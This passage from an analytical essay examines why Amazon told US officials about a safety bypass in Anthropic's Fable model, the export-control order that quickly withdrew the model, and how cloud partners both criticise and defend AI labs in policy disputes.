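Amazon more plausibly wanted to protect its own cloud business. It runs computers for banks and government agencies. If hackers had used Fable to attack those customers, and it came out that Amazon had known about the bypass and said nothing, the customers would have been furious. Amazon's statement emphasised that it is a cloud provider with many public and private customers. Because the government is one of them, Amazon also had a reason to be frank when officials wanted to know more. No report suggests that it got anything in return. This motive fits well with an honest security report, because Amazon could have served both purposes with the same phone call.

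Amazon probably did not intend the outcome. The government had never used export controls to withdraw a widely used commercial AI model, so Jassy would have struggled to predict that it would do so within a day. But he almost certainly knew that the administration and Anthropic were on bad terms, and he could have expected some kind of trouble. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon afterwards stayed out of the negotiations between Anthropic and the government. Some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched", while others were sorry they had never got to use Fable.

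Amazon therefore most likely made a genuine report, partly to protect its own customers, and did not expect the order that followed.

### Partners as critics and defenders

Amazon's warning helped bring about an order within about a day. The Pentagon cases in which briefs were filed for Anthropic took months, and by late September Anthropic had won one and lost the other. Courts work more slowly than calls to officials, but Amazon's warning also reached officials who already distrusted Anthropic and were quick to believe criticism of it. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, as Herrera and Nolan note, citing The Washington Post, so Amazon's report may have affected when the government acted more than whether it did.

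A partner can criticise and defend a lab at the same time. On 17 June, while Fable was offline, Chamber of Progress, one of Amazon's trade groups, supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case by signing EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). Neither Microsoft nor Google is on record defending Anthropic against the June order, although the order also took Fable off their clouds. They may have thought it risky to publicly oppose a security order that might soon end.

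Partners defended Anthropic in public statements and court filings, but Amazon criticised it in private. Jassy's calls became public only because people talked to reporters. Other complaints from partners to officials about a lab may have gone unreported, so the public record probably makes partners look more loyal than they are.

Neither episode changed what Anthropic asked for. It kept its limits on military use and continued to call for a law that would let the government block models. But Anthropic now knows that a partner with access to its models can cause it serious trouble in Washington, perhaps without meaning to. A partner could threaten to cause such trouble in a policy dispute, though Amazon would risk billions of dollars of its own by following through.
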